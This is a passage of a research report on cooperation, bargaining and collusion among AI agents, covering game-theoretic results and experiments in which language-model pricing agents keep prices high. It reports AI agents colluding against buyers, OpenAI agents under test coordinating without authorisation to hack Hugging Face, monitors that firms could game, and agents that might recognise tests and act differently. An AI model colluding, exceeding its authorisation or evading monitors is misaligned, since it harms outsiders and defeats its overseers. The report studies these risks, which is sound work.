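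Both routines also have to propose the same improvement. After a clash over the 10, one agent might propose 3 each while the other proposes 5 for itself and 3 for its partner, so they disagree about shares again. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by having each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other's program. If the sets overlap, a rule selects an outcome in the overlap that the players cannot jointly improve on by switching to another outcome in the overlap.

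With this procedure, players have no reason to accept less than a minimum, so each gets at least the lowest payoff it would receive in any efficient outcome. The proof needs two further conditions. First, if players add outcomes to the overlap that are at least as good for everyone as the current choice, the rule must not select something worse for anyone. Second, each player must be certain that adding outcomes to its set to reach this minimum won't cause its partner to withdraw offers. The second condition is plausible because the added outcomes give the partner no more than what it already had or its own minimum, whichever is higher, so the partner has little reason to exploit the concession.

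In the paper's example, two AI assistants are choosing a time for a meeting. The first slot gives a payoff of 3 to the first user and 1 to the second, the second slot reverses these payoffs, and the third gives each user 1. If the assistants insist on different slots, no meeting happens and both users get 0. The first two slots are efficient, and each user gets 1 from the one they like less, so the guarantee raises the result of a failed negotiation from 0 each to at least 1 each.

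The guarantee is much less useful when agents are dividing a fixed sum. If every split of the 10 is possible, some efficient splits leave an agent with 2 or less, so the guaranteed minimum is no better than a clash. If the only efficient deals gave each agent between 4 and 6, each agent would be guaranteed at least 4.

More rounds of renegotiation don't necessarily help. DiGiovanni and colleagues construct cases in which each player concedes almost nothing because it expects the other to concede almost everything in the last round. Both end up with payoffs only slightly above the minimum.

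The model also assumes that players know each other's payoffs, read each other's code perfectly, can recognise a renegotiation routine, and agree to take part. The belief that nobody will punish renegotiation is the most fragile condition, because a single early commitment never to deal with renegotiators would make it false. DiGiovanni's agenda treats this as a practical risk, because AIs or their supervisors might lock in commitments incompatible with safe improvements before anyone has considered them.

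### Private information

Bargaining can also fail because agents don't know what a deal is worth to each other. Suppose a seller has an item that is worth 3 to her, and a buyer values it at either 4 or 10, with equal probability. Only the buyer knows which. If the seller asks for 4, she always sells and gains 1. If she asks for 10, she sells half the time and gains 3.5 on average. So she asks for 10, and half the time the item goes unsold even though both would gain from a price between 3 and 4.

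A rule fixing the price at 3.50 would solve this problem, but no rule works in general. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether the buyer's is higher, no voluntary procedure without outside money can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the item more. Each side can gain by misrepresenting its valuation, and removing that incentive means giving up some worthwhile trades.

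Agents that can prove what they know might escape this result. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which two countries are close to war over some territory. The first country offers a split without knowing whether the second's army is strong or weak, and they fight if the second refuses.

A numerical example shows why they might fight. Suppose the territory is worth 1, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and the second country would win a war with probability 0.8 if strong and 0.3 if weak. A strong country will accept no less than 0.7, and a weak one no less than 0.2. If both types are equally likely, the first country gets 0.3 by offering 0.7, and 0.45 on average by offering 0.2. It therefore offers 0.2, and a strong opponent fights, although both countries would have done better with any split that gave the strong country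 between 0.7 and 0.9.

The second country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. At present the first country does not attack the weak point, because attacking the wrong place would lose it more than attacking the right one would gain. Once it knew the location, it would attack there. If the second country is strong, it may therefore prefer to keep the location secret and fight.

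DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a commitment device that makes both disclosure and action conditional. The second country's device reveals its information only if the first country's device will offer the agreed split and leave the weak point alone. A country that submits any other device learns nothing and is punished. They prove that with such devices, players can achieve any feasible payoffs, including all efficient ones, that give each player, whatever its private information, at least what it could get under that punishment.

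DiGiovanni and Clifton's model assumes that players can prove their information and cannot lie about it, and they say that current systems lack the abilities the model requires. Their result, like Tennenholtz's, is a folk theorem, so the countries must still argue over which split their devices should require.

### When simulation makes both sides worse off

The hidden weak point may also explain why predicting another agent can be harmful. Running a copy of a partner's program can support cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But in 2023 Vojtěch Kovařík, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer modelled games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other, and showed that in some settings this option makes both players worse off.

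A simple example shows how the power to commit can create conflict. Bob can store his valuables with Alice in one of two safes, which he picks at random. If Alice leaves the safes alone, both gain 2. If she breaks into the safe he used, she gains 3 and Bob loses 3. If she breaks into the other one, she loses 3. Because she doesn't know which safe he used, a break-in would earn her 0 on average, which is less than the 2 she gets by leaving the safes alone, so Bob can trust her.

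Now suppose Alice can run an exact copy of Bob's program at no cost and see which safe it picks. If Bob stored anything, she would use the copy to find the right safe and take the contents. Bob foresees this and stores nothing, so both get 0. Alice would like to give up the ability to simulate him, but she has to convince him that she has done so. Bob could also protect himself by picking a safe at random, using a source of randomness that her copy cannot reproduce.

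### Who commits first

Whether commitments help can also depend on the order in which agents make them. Geffner studies this in games where one player, the sender, has private information and advises another, the receiver, who then acts. For instance, a shopkeeper knows whether a product is defective but gains from selling it either way, so a customer has little reason to trust the shopkeeper's recommendation.

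A guarantee can fix this. Suppose the product costs 6 and is equally likely to be sound or defective. A sound one is worth 10 to the customer and a defective one is worth nothing, so the average value is 5 and the customer won't buy without good advice. If the shopkeeper commits to pay back 7 for a defective product, each defective sale loses the shop 1. The shopkeeper will then recommend only sound products, and the customer can safely follow the advice. The receiver can also make a promise. For example, a customer can offer a technician a tip for a successful repair so that the technician won't push a replacement.

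In Geffner's model, the players make these promises before the sender learns anything, and someone later verifies the facts and enforces payment. He compares the best and worst equilibria under three arrangements:

| Who commits | Best equilibrium | Worst equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Sender first | May fall short of the greatest possible total | No lower total than the best fixed action gives |
| Receiver first | Always reaches the greatest possible total | Can be worse than without commitments |
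| Both at once | May fall short of the greatest possible total | Can be worse than every equilibrium without commitments |

A fixed action is one the receiver takes whatever the facts, such as never buying. Letting the sender commit first protects the players against a bad outcome but can make the best one unreachable. Letting the receiver commit first keeps the best outcome reachable but doesn't protect against a bad one. Simultaneous commitments guarantee neither, and they can reduce the total payoff even when each player's promise is strictly its best response to the other's. Similarly, in the example with 10 to share, the agents do worst when each commits without seeing what the other has done.

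Several equilibria remain when the receiver goes first, even if the order is well chosen. Geffner's results also rely on outside verification of the facts and assume players can promise any amount.

### Adding an option to change the rules

Agents can also influence which game they play by making new options available. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *The Poisoned Apple Effect*, studied markets in which two parties, Alice and Bob, each choose an AI model to act for them. A regulator first chooses the rules whose equilibrium gives the fairest or most efficient result, including whether the models can exchange messages and how long they can bargain.

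Shapira and colleagues used a dataset of more than 580,000 decisions by 13 language models in bargaining, trading and persuasion games to estimate how well each model would do. They calculated the equilibrium when only some of the models were available, then added one more model and let the regulator choose again.

In the main example, two parties, Alice and Bob, start with four models and have to divide a sum. A regulator who cares about fairness chooses rules under which Alice gets 0.49 and Bob 0.50, with a fairness score of 1.00. Alice then releases a fifth model. If the rules stayed the same, she would use it and fairness would fall to 0.976, so the regulator switches to rules that score 0.990. Under the new rules, neither party uses the fifth model, but Alice gets 0.52 and Bob 0.46. Releasing the model helped Alice because the regulator had to allow for the possibility that she would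 use it.

Shapira and colleagues simulated more than 50,000 such cases. In about a third of the cases where the additional model helped one party and hurt the other, neither party used it. Keeping the old rules was also risky, because the regulator's measure then got worse in roughly 40 per cent of cases.

The researchers chose which model to add, however, so these figures don't show how often a party could find and release one that served its purpose. The simulated regulator also responds mechanically to each release. A regulator that expected manipulation could ban the new model or refuse to change the rules for a model that nobody had used yet. Refusing to change the rules would fail in the main example, because Alice would then use the new model.

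## When cooperation among AIs harms everyone else

So far, this report has counted only the players' own payoffs. But an equilibrium that is bad for every player can be good for people outside the game, who lose when the players escape it. In a competitive market, for example, firms selling the same product would all earn more if they all charged more, but their customers pay less because the firms don't coordinate.

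Collusion is cooperation among some agents at the expense of people or agents outside their agreement. Hammond and colleagues list it as a third kind of failure, alongside miscoordination and conflict. Unlike those two, it gets worse as agents get better at cooperating.

### A cartel as an escape from the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus the total number of units they make. Each firm chooses its quantity without knowing the other's choice, a model that economists call Cournot competition. If the other firm makes $q_j$ units, a firm that makes $q_i$ earns

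$$q_i\,(12 - q_i - q_j),$$

which is largest when $q_i = (12 - q_j)/2$. This holds for both firms only when each makes 4 units. The price is then 4 and each firm earns 16. Buyers gain too, because most of them would have paid more. The keenest would have paid almost 12 and the last exactly 4, so their total gain on 8 units is $\tfrac12 \times 8 \times 8 = 32$.

If the firms collude to maximize their combined profit, each makes 3 units. The price rises to 6, each firm earns 18, and buyers gain $\tfrac12 \times 6 \times 6 = 18$. The firms' combined profit rises by 4 but the buyers' gain falls by 14, so total welfare falls from 64 to 54. The lost 10 is the value to buyers of the two units no longer made, which would have cost nothing to make.

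The table shows what happens when each firm chooses between 3 and 4 units.

| | Other firm makes 3 | Other firm makes 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Make 3** | 18, 18 (buyers 18) | 15, 20 (buyers 24.5) |
| **Make 4** | 20, 15 (buyers 24.5) | 16, 16 (buyers 32) |

For the firms, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which making 3 units is cooperation. Making 4 is dominant, but both firms would be better off if both made 3. The tools from earlier sections also work here. If a firm that makes 4 against a partner's 3 has to pay the partner 2.5, making 3 becomes dominant. If the firms meet repeatedly and the chance of another round is at least one half, the grim trigger strategy sustains the cartel without a contract. The efficiency theorem of Haupt and colleagues also applies, but its total reward includes only the agents in the game. Here that total is the 36 the firms earn together as a cartel.

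### Software that keeps prices high

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three co-authors showed that simple pricing programs could learn on their own, without communicating, to keep prices above the competitive level. The programs set prices in a simulated market using Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. They also learned to respond to a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several periods. Sceptics doubted that real firms would use such programs, because the programs need long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit them.

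Language models can set prices without special training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods in the same kind of market. They instructed each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Prices settled above the competitive level, and under one version of the instructions profits were close to a monopoly's. Prices were lower, but still above the competitive level, under another version that included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more.

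Fish and colleagues also tested why the agents avoided cutting prices. They rewound the simulations, replaced an agent's notes to itself with a sentence advising it to avoid a price war, and ran them again. The agent then set substantially higher prices. A 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

Real competitors may not be identical, as these agents were. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. A patient agent in this experiment is one instructed to consider profit over a long horizon.

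| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program | 2% or 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The lower figure for Q-learning is for a program that had stopped learning, and the higher one is for a program that was still learning. Differences in patience or data weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it.

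Having more sellers from different providers is not a dependable protection either. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in each market, using the cheapest models from four providers with reasoning at its lowest setting. Four Claude agents captured 79 per cent of the possible gain in profit from the competitive level to the monopoly level, four Gemini agents 72 per cent and four DeepSeek agents 24 per cent. Four GPT agents captured none of it, because they priced above the monopoly level and lost customers. Mixed markets were not significantly less collusive overall than markets with one model, although those with one seller from each provider were. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to raise the price, and the other sellers tended to profit from the increase. Gemini earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged slightly less.

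The way a firm deploys a model can also affect prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer, so competition should push prices down almost to cost. Agents that saw the full history of rivals' prices and chose a new price every period could keep prices high when facing copies of themselves. Prices moved towards the competitive level when agents worked from summaries and only occasionally updated the range from which their prices were drawn. An auditor who examined only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the difference. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026), which tested nine models, concludes that reading what agents write about their reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard either.

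Together, these experiments suggest that collusion is not limited to one model or one set of instructions. It is far less certain how much collusion would raise prices outside a simulation. Keppo and colleagues note that firms started using language models for pricing too recently for large-scale public data to exist. Lee cites a 2024 study of older pricing software, which found that profit margins in German petrol retailing rose when both firms in a local duopoly adopted the software, but not when only one did.

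Cooperating agents can also harm outsiders other than customers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested coordinated without authorisation to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes.

### An experiment with a simulated enforcer

A penalty might stop agents that collude for profit. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested this in repeated Cournot markets with two firms and two products. Each firm could make one product more cheaply than the other, and each round it chose how much of each to make. The firms could not talk, but they saw past prices, quantities and profits, and kept notes between rounds. In an earlier experiment with this design, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), firms tended to divide the market, each concentrating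 on the product it made more cheaply.

The researchers compared three regimes:

- **No rules.** The agents simply maximised profit.
- **A written prohibition.** Each agent's instructions banned coordination, market division and holding back output to raise prices, and warned that its decisions might be monitored.
- **Monitoring and sanctions.** A program checked the market every round against published rules and could warn, fine or suspend a firm.

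The monitoring program checked for firms changing output together, unusually similar output, one firm dominating a product, and firms specialising in one product. Fines started at 35 per cent of a round's profit and rose to 100 per cent for repeat offenders. Firms could earn relief with two consecutive rounds of improvement. The enforcer did not alter their decisions, but every round it informed both firms of their current status and how to improve it.

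The design rests on a simple condition for deterrence. If $\Delta\pi$ is a firm's gain per round from collusion, $p$ the probability that evidence triggers a sanction and $S$ the expected loss from that sanction, deterrence requires

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi.$$

In the duopoly above, each firm gains 2 per round from the cartel. If the chance of detection is one in four, the sanction must cost at least 8.

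Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured collusion by concentration and specialisation. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product, which for two firms runs from 0.5 for an equal split to 1 for a monopoly. Specialisation is the standard deviation of a firm's output across the two products, divided by its average output. They compared each measure with its value in the Cournot equilibrium, and an excess of 0.5 means 50 per cent above that value. They combined the two measures into a scale from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

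GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash were each paired with a copy of themselves and with each of the other two models, making six pairings. Each pairing played 15 times under each regime, for 90 runs per regime.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
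| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Excess concentration | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Excess specialisation (highest firm) | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 |
| Firms' total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Sanctions lowered the average score in all six pairings. The written prohibition had no consistent effect. Under it, the score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with two copies of Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with two copies of GPT-5 Mini. Mixed pairs colluded about as much as identical ones.

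The enforcer rarely deterred collusion from the start. It acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and its first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average. If the threat alone had been enough, there would have been hardly any fines, so the enforcer seems to have corrected firms continuously instead. Some of that correction may have come from the notices, which repeatedly advised firms to make more of both products. The comparison can't separate the effect of that advice from the effect of the fines.

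A bigger problem is that the researchers scored the results on concentration and specialisation, the same two measures the enforcer penalised. The experiment therefore shows that sanctions can change the behaviour they target, but not that they protect buyers. Lower profits don't prove that either, because fines also reduce profits.

Signs of collusion can appear when firms are competing and be absent when they are colluding. In the duopoly above, each firm has half the market whether they compete or collude, so concentration is 0.5 either way. Their outputs are also equal in both cases, so unusually similar output would not distinguish a cartel from competition. The enforcer might notice if both firms cut output in the same round, but not if each had made 3 units from the beginning.

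It is also possible to make the opposite error and mistake conduct that helps buyers for harmful collusion. In the 2024 experiment, the price of each product was 100 minus half its total output, and a unit cost 40 or 50 to make. Firms often settled on about 80 units of the product they could make more cheaply and 5 of the other. That would put total output of each product at 85 and the price at 57.50, compared with about 73 and 63.30 under ordinary competition (the Cournot equilibrium). Buyers would have paid less, yet the scale above counts this much specialisation as severe collusion, because it partly measures a sensible division of labour.

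Real enforcers also have a harder job than this one, which saw every quantity and imposed fines immediately, without having to prove anything to a court. The researchers tuned the enforcer's settings in trial runs of the same market before fixing them for the main experiment. They acknowledge that two-firm markets leave out a great deal, and that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds. Their results are good evidence that a written ban does little by itself when collusion is profitable, but they provide much less evidence about how well a regulator could police a market when it doesn't know the costs and the firms are trying to hide their collusion.

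### Choosing the parties and the enforcer

The natural reply is that the cartel harms buyers because they have no part in the agreement, not because its members cooperate. The remedy would then be to choose who is party to the agreement and who enforces it.

Coase's argument supports this reply. In the duopoly, buyers lose 14 from the cartel and the firms gain 4, so buyers could pay the firms between 4 and 14 to keep competing, and everyone would be better off than under the cartel. Both sides could do better still if the firms made 12 units and gave them away. This is the best outcome because the product costs nothing to make, and it is worth 72 to buyers. The firms would agree for any payment above the 32 they earn by competing, which would leave buyers with up to 40, compared with 32 under competition.

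But there are usually many buyers. If 1,400 of them each lose 0.01, each would rather let the others pay, so the buyers face a social dilemma of their own. AI agents might make it easier for them to organise, but that wouldn't help people who can't take part, such as future customers or the owners of a system that agents attack. These people need someone to act for them, which is the argument for an outside enforcer.

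The enforcer's simplest option is to refuse to enforce harmful agreements. A contract that makes a firm pay 2.5 for overproducing has no effect if no court or platform will collect the money. However, none of the pricing agents above had an enforceable contract. They relied on repeated interaction, which needs no outside enforcement, so the enforcer would have to act against collusion directly.

One way is to restrict how the largest firms behave. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, ran a five-firm market in which GPT-4 agents chose quantities, and prices averaged 12 to 32 per cent above the competitive level. They then made the two largest firms, which together held 60 per cent of the market, choose the quantity that would have been most profitable given the others' output in the previous round. Prices fell almost to the competitive level. There were only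 three runs of each version, and the model is now old, but the duopoly shows why prices would fall. If one firm follows this rule and the other makes 3 units, the first makes 4.5 and leaves the second with a profit of 13.5, so holding back doesn't pay.

The rule puts the firm that must follow it at a disadvantage. A rival that knows about the rule can make 6 units, and the regulated firm then responds with 3. The price falls to 3, the rival earns 18 and the regulated firm earns only 9. Buyers gain 40.5, but a firm would have good reason to resist being the regulated one. The regulator would also have to know enough about demand and costs to check whether the firm was complying.

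An enforcer that judges firms by their prices and quantities also needs to know their costs to tell collusion from competition. Suppose two firms each make 3 units and sell them at 6 apiece. If production is free, this is the cartel outcome. But firms whose units cost 3 to make would do the same when competing, since each would make $(12 - 3)/3 = 3$ units.

Even an enforcer that knows the costs must decide whose interests count. Fishing crews who agree to catch less are acting as a cartel, which may raise the price of fish but can also save the stock. Suppose each unit produced in the duopoly causes pollution that costs the neighbours $h$. Total welfare is then $64 - 8h$ under competition and $54 - 6h$ under the cartel, so the cartel is better for society if $h$ is above 5, although buyers still lose from it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues discuss a 2026 survey of anti-collusion mechanisms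 that calls the difficulty of telling harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation the boundary problem.

A blanket ban on agreements about price or output avoids having to measure welfare in each case, but it would also apply to the fishing crews. Exempting agreements that an enforcer has approved in advance would help, provided the agents write them down. Contracts, mediators and published programs have an advantage here because the enforcer can read the terms before anyone acts on them. When cooperation rests on repeated play, there may be no terms to read, which is also a legal difficulty because competition law generally requires evidence of an agreement. Fish and colleagues point out that several merchants could each adopt a language model in good faith and end up with collusive prices that none of them intended.

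Unlike with human managers, an enforcer could rerun AI agents from any point and change one thing at a time, as Fish and colleagues did in their experiment. For example, it could put the agents in a simulated market with known costs and see whether they respond to a rival's price cut with a price war. Given what Bichler and colleagues found, it would have to test the firm's complete system, including how often the agent updates its prices and what it sees of the market. The test would fail if the agents recognised it and behaved differently.

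Enforcers could instead limit what competing agents know about one another. Collusion is weaker between sellers with unequal data, and Keppo and colleagues see this as support for the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, a maker of rent-setting software. That case targeted information sharing among competitors. But limiting information can also prevent useful cooperation, since Duclaux and colleagues found that agents cooperate more when they have more information about each other. Such limits are best suited to agents that have no legitimate reason to coordinate, such as competing sellers or a system and the monitor that checks it.

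Outside enforcement is therefore most likely to separate harmful cooperation from useful cooperation when harm to outsiders is measurable and agents have to make their agreements in a form others can inspect. It also helps if the agents need the enforcer for their useful agreements, because it can then threaten to stop enforcing those if they collude. Agents that can enforce their own agreements have less to lose from this threat. Hanson's hope that robots will share a legal system with humans depends on the robots having a similar need for that system.

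## Whether AI agents find and use the better equilibrium

Contracts, mediators and readable code make good equilibria possible, but optimists and sceptics disagree about whether agents will reach them. Optimists expect capable agents to find an outcome they all prefer. Sceptics reply that someone has to design a workable agreement, the others have to recognise that it works, and each has to expect the rest to go along with it. Researchers have recently begun testing language models on these tasks, so the dispute is now partly empirical.

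### Four mechanisms compared

The broadest test comes from Tewolde and colleagues. Their theorem, described in the opening section, is that repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts can each sustain an outcome that every player prefers, but universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four.

In the proof, every player has the same plan, and everyone returns to the original equilibrium if anyone departs from the plan. With contracts, for example, each player proposes a contract with a payment that makes cooperation dominant, approves only that contract, and defects if a different one wins. The plan is simple, but real agents don't receive it in advance, so each has to work out something compatible with what the others are doing.

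To see whether language models manage this, Tewolde and colleagues tested six configurations: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the older GPT-4o, and the small open model Qwen3-30B. They instructed each to maximise its own points. The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma from the opening section and three other social dilemmas:

- **Traveler's Dilemma.** Two players each pick a number from 2 to 5. If they match, both get that number. Otherwise, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. Both would like to settle on 5, but each gains by going one lower, down to 2.
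- **Trust Game.** One player decides whether to invest more with a partner, who simultaneously decides whether to share the returns. Investing and sharing gives each 10, but the partner gets 20 by keeping everything.
- **Public Goods Game.** Three players each keep 1 point or contribute it. The contributions grow by half and all three share them equally, so everyone gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.

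Under repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, they changed partners every round and saw each new partner's recent record. A fuller version of the record also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. For mediation and contracts, every agent proposed a design, voted on all the proposals, and then decided whether to use the winning one. Every combination of models played three times, making more than 50,000 decisions in total.

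The table rescales average payoffs so that 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 what they get if all cooperate.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Public Goods Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, simple records | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
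| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Under the theorem, the mechanisms are equally capable of supporting cooperation, so these gaps must come from how easily the models find and follow a cooperative plan. Repetition was the best mechanism in the Trust Game but did poorly in the Public Goods Game, where a player can't punish a free rider without also hurting the third player. Contracts avoid this problem because only a player who defects has to pay.

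### Why reputation did badly

A record of defection is hard to interpret, because the agent may have cheated a cooperative partner or punished a cheat. The proof deals with this through a rule called standing. Every player starts in good standing and loses it by defecting against a partner in good standing, and players cooperate only with partners who still have it. The rule requires the fuller records, because a player must know the standing of everyone its current partner played earlier.

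The models nevertheless cooperated less when the fuller records were available in all four games. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had just defected. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. Partners without a record appear only in the first round, so some of this last difference may be a general decline in cooperation over time.

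When Tewolde and colleagues raised the chance of future rounds from 0.7 to 0.9 in the Prisoner's Dilemma with simple records, the average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.32. This also goes against the theory, which says that a higher chance of future rounds should make cooperation easier to sustain because players have more to lose. The models were evidently not calculating the value of a good reputation in the way the proof assumes.

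### Designing an agreement and using it

The models were much better at designing contracts. In these experiments, a contract set how many points a player would receive from the others, or pay to them, for each action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract that awards 2 points to any player who cooperates makes cooperation dominant. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each gets 2. If only one does, the cooperator gets 2 and the defector gets 1.

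Cooperation was at least weakly dominant under 81 per cent of the contracts that models proposed for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 94 per cent of those for the Public Goods Game. The Trust Game was harder, with Claude's contracts succeeding 83 per cent of the time and the other models' only 50 to 67 per cent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, 80 to 89 per cent of the mediators that models proposed made it an equilibrium for everyone to hand over their decisions to the mediator.

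Voting makes up for some bad designs. If each of two proposals has an 80 per cent chance of working and their failures are independent, at least one works 96 per cent of the time. The voters then only have to recognise a proposal that works. In most of the games, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

The weaker models had more trouble with the last step. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, handing the decision to a good mediator is never worse than defecting, but GPT-4o and Qwen often didn't do it. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that an action was dominant and then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". Across the four games, GPT-4o scored 0.24 under mediation and Qwen scored 0.58, while the other four configurations scored between 0.76 and 0.87. Contracts were easier to use because cooperation was plainly the best action once everyone had signed.

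The average score for contracts combines very different results for individual models. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts. In the Public Goods Game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have received if nobody had contributed, though its results varied widely between runs.

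### The stag hunt

Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt in which two hunters each got 5 if both hunted the stag. The ranking of the mechanisms nearly reversed in this game.

| Mechanism | Average payoff in the stag hunt |
|---|---|
| None | 3.67 |
| Contracts | 4.33 |
| Mediation | 4.71 |
| Repetition | 4.79 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 4.89 |
| Reputation, simple records | 4.96 |

This fits the difference between the two kinds of game. Hunters already want to hunt stag if their partner will, so they mainly need evidence about the partner. A record provides that evidence. A contract changes incentives that need little change, and it adds several steps at which an agent can make a mistake. GPT-4o and Qwen each averaged only 3.53 with contracts.

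Without any mechanism, the models often failed to coordinate on hunting stag, even though both players hunting stag is an equilibrium and the best outcome for everyone. GPT-5.2 averaged 3.42, slightly less than the much cheaper Qwen at 3.56. Even in a two-player game, aligned incentives and a strong model did not guarantee the better equilibrium.

### What happens as better models spread

Users may abandon models that earn little. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, starting with equal shares of the six configurations and running 1,000 steps. In each step, a model with share $x_i$ and average payoff $u_i$ against the current population moves to a new share

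$$x_i' = \frac{x_i\, e^{0.1 u_i}}{\sum_j x_j\, e^{0.1 u_j}}.$$

Average welfare rose to 0.99 under repetition and to about 1 under mediation and contracts. With no mechanism, it fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Tewolde and colleagues did not run the simulation for reputation, because partners changed constantly and the results therefore don't provide a payoff for each pairing of models.

GPT-4o's record in the Prisoner's Dilemma shows why selection reduced cooperation without a mechanism but increased it with a mediator. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time and earned 0.72 on average, while every other configuration earned more than 1. As it lost its share of the population, the little cooperation there was disappeared. With a mediator, GPT-4o earned 1.31 and the best models about 2, because it often failed to delegate its decision to the mediator. It again lost its share, but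 this removed the matches in which it had disrupted cooperation, and the remaining models cooperated every time.

Selection therefore favours whichever models respond best to the game's incentives. But the simulation assumes that users can see which models earn more and are free to switch to them. It also assumes that the models never change and that nobody introduces a new one designed to exploit the survivors.

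Selection can also produce cooperation by removing variety. In the repeated Traveler's Dilemma, the average payoff rose from 3.08 to the maximum of 5. Against the final population, Gemini with reasoning earned 5 and no other configuration averaged more than 4.21, so that population must have consisted almost entirely of Gemini with reasoning playing against copies of itself. The rise in payoff is therefore much weaker evidence that agents from different developers would learn to cooperate.

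Under repetition, the outcome also depends on how common cooperation is at the start. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from the opening section, grim trigger earns more than constant defection only if more than a quarter of the population plays it. Below that share, selection leads to universal defection. The six configurations already cooperated often under repetition, so the simulation began well above any such threshold. A sound mediator removes the threshold, because delegating to it is never worse than defecting and sometimes better. Delegation would therefore spread among defectors even if only a few players began doing it.

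### How far the results carry over to powerful agents

The trend among the six configurations suggests that stronger models released since these experiments would use mediators and contracts at least as well. The games were tiny, with at most four actions, a complete list of payoffs and no uncertainty about what cooperation meant. The models may also have remembered the answers from their training data. The actions had neutral labels such as A0 and A1, but in a sample response Gemini recognised "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma". Tewolde and colleagues suspect that this familiarity helps explain why models did best in that game.

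The researchers acknowledge that three runs per combination are too few to say much about any particular pair of models. The averages are more reliable, but they cover only four games. Results for repetition ranged from 0.33 to 0.89 across those games, so a different selection of games could easily change how the mechanisms rank.

A more serious limitation is that the format gave agents little room to fight over how to divide the gains from cooperation. A contract set the same payment for an action whoever took it, so the payments cancelled out whenever everyone cooperated. A mediator had to play the same action for everyone who used it. So no agent could propose mutual cooperation on terms that gave it a larger share, or bind itself in advance to rejecting an equal split. These moves cause clashes when agents have stronger powers to commit. The experiments test whether agents can find and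 adopt a roughly fair agreement, which is easier than choosing among agreements that favour different agents.

The experimenter also enforced every contract perfectly and told each agent to maximise its points. The models cooperated without being told to be kind, which makes their cooperation more impressive in one way. In their written reasoning, they most often cited self-interest as their reason for cooperating. But an agent working for a real user must first work out what the user wants, and its partners will be less sure of its goals.

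### Language models that write programs

Agents that can read and understand each other's code could cooperate without an outside enforcer. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether models understand such code, using 239 programs that people wrote for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model had to predict from the code whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner who always cooperates.

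The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84 per cent of the time when they replaced nearly all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Other models did much better when they wrote out their reasoning. Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code, for example, rose from 40 to 80 per cent. Programs that used randomness were harder to predict.

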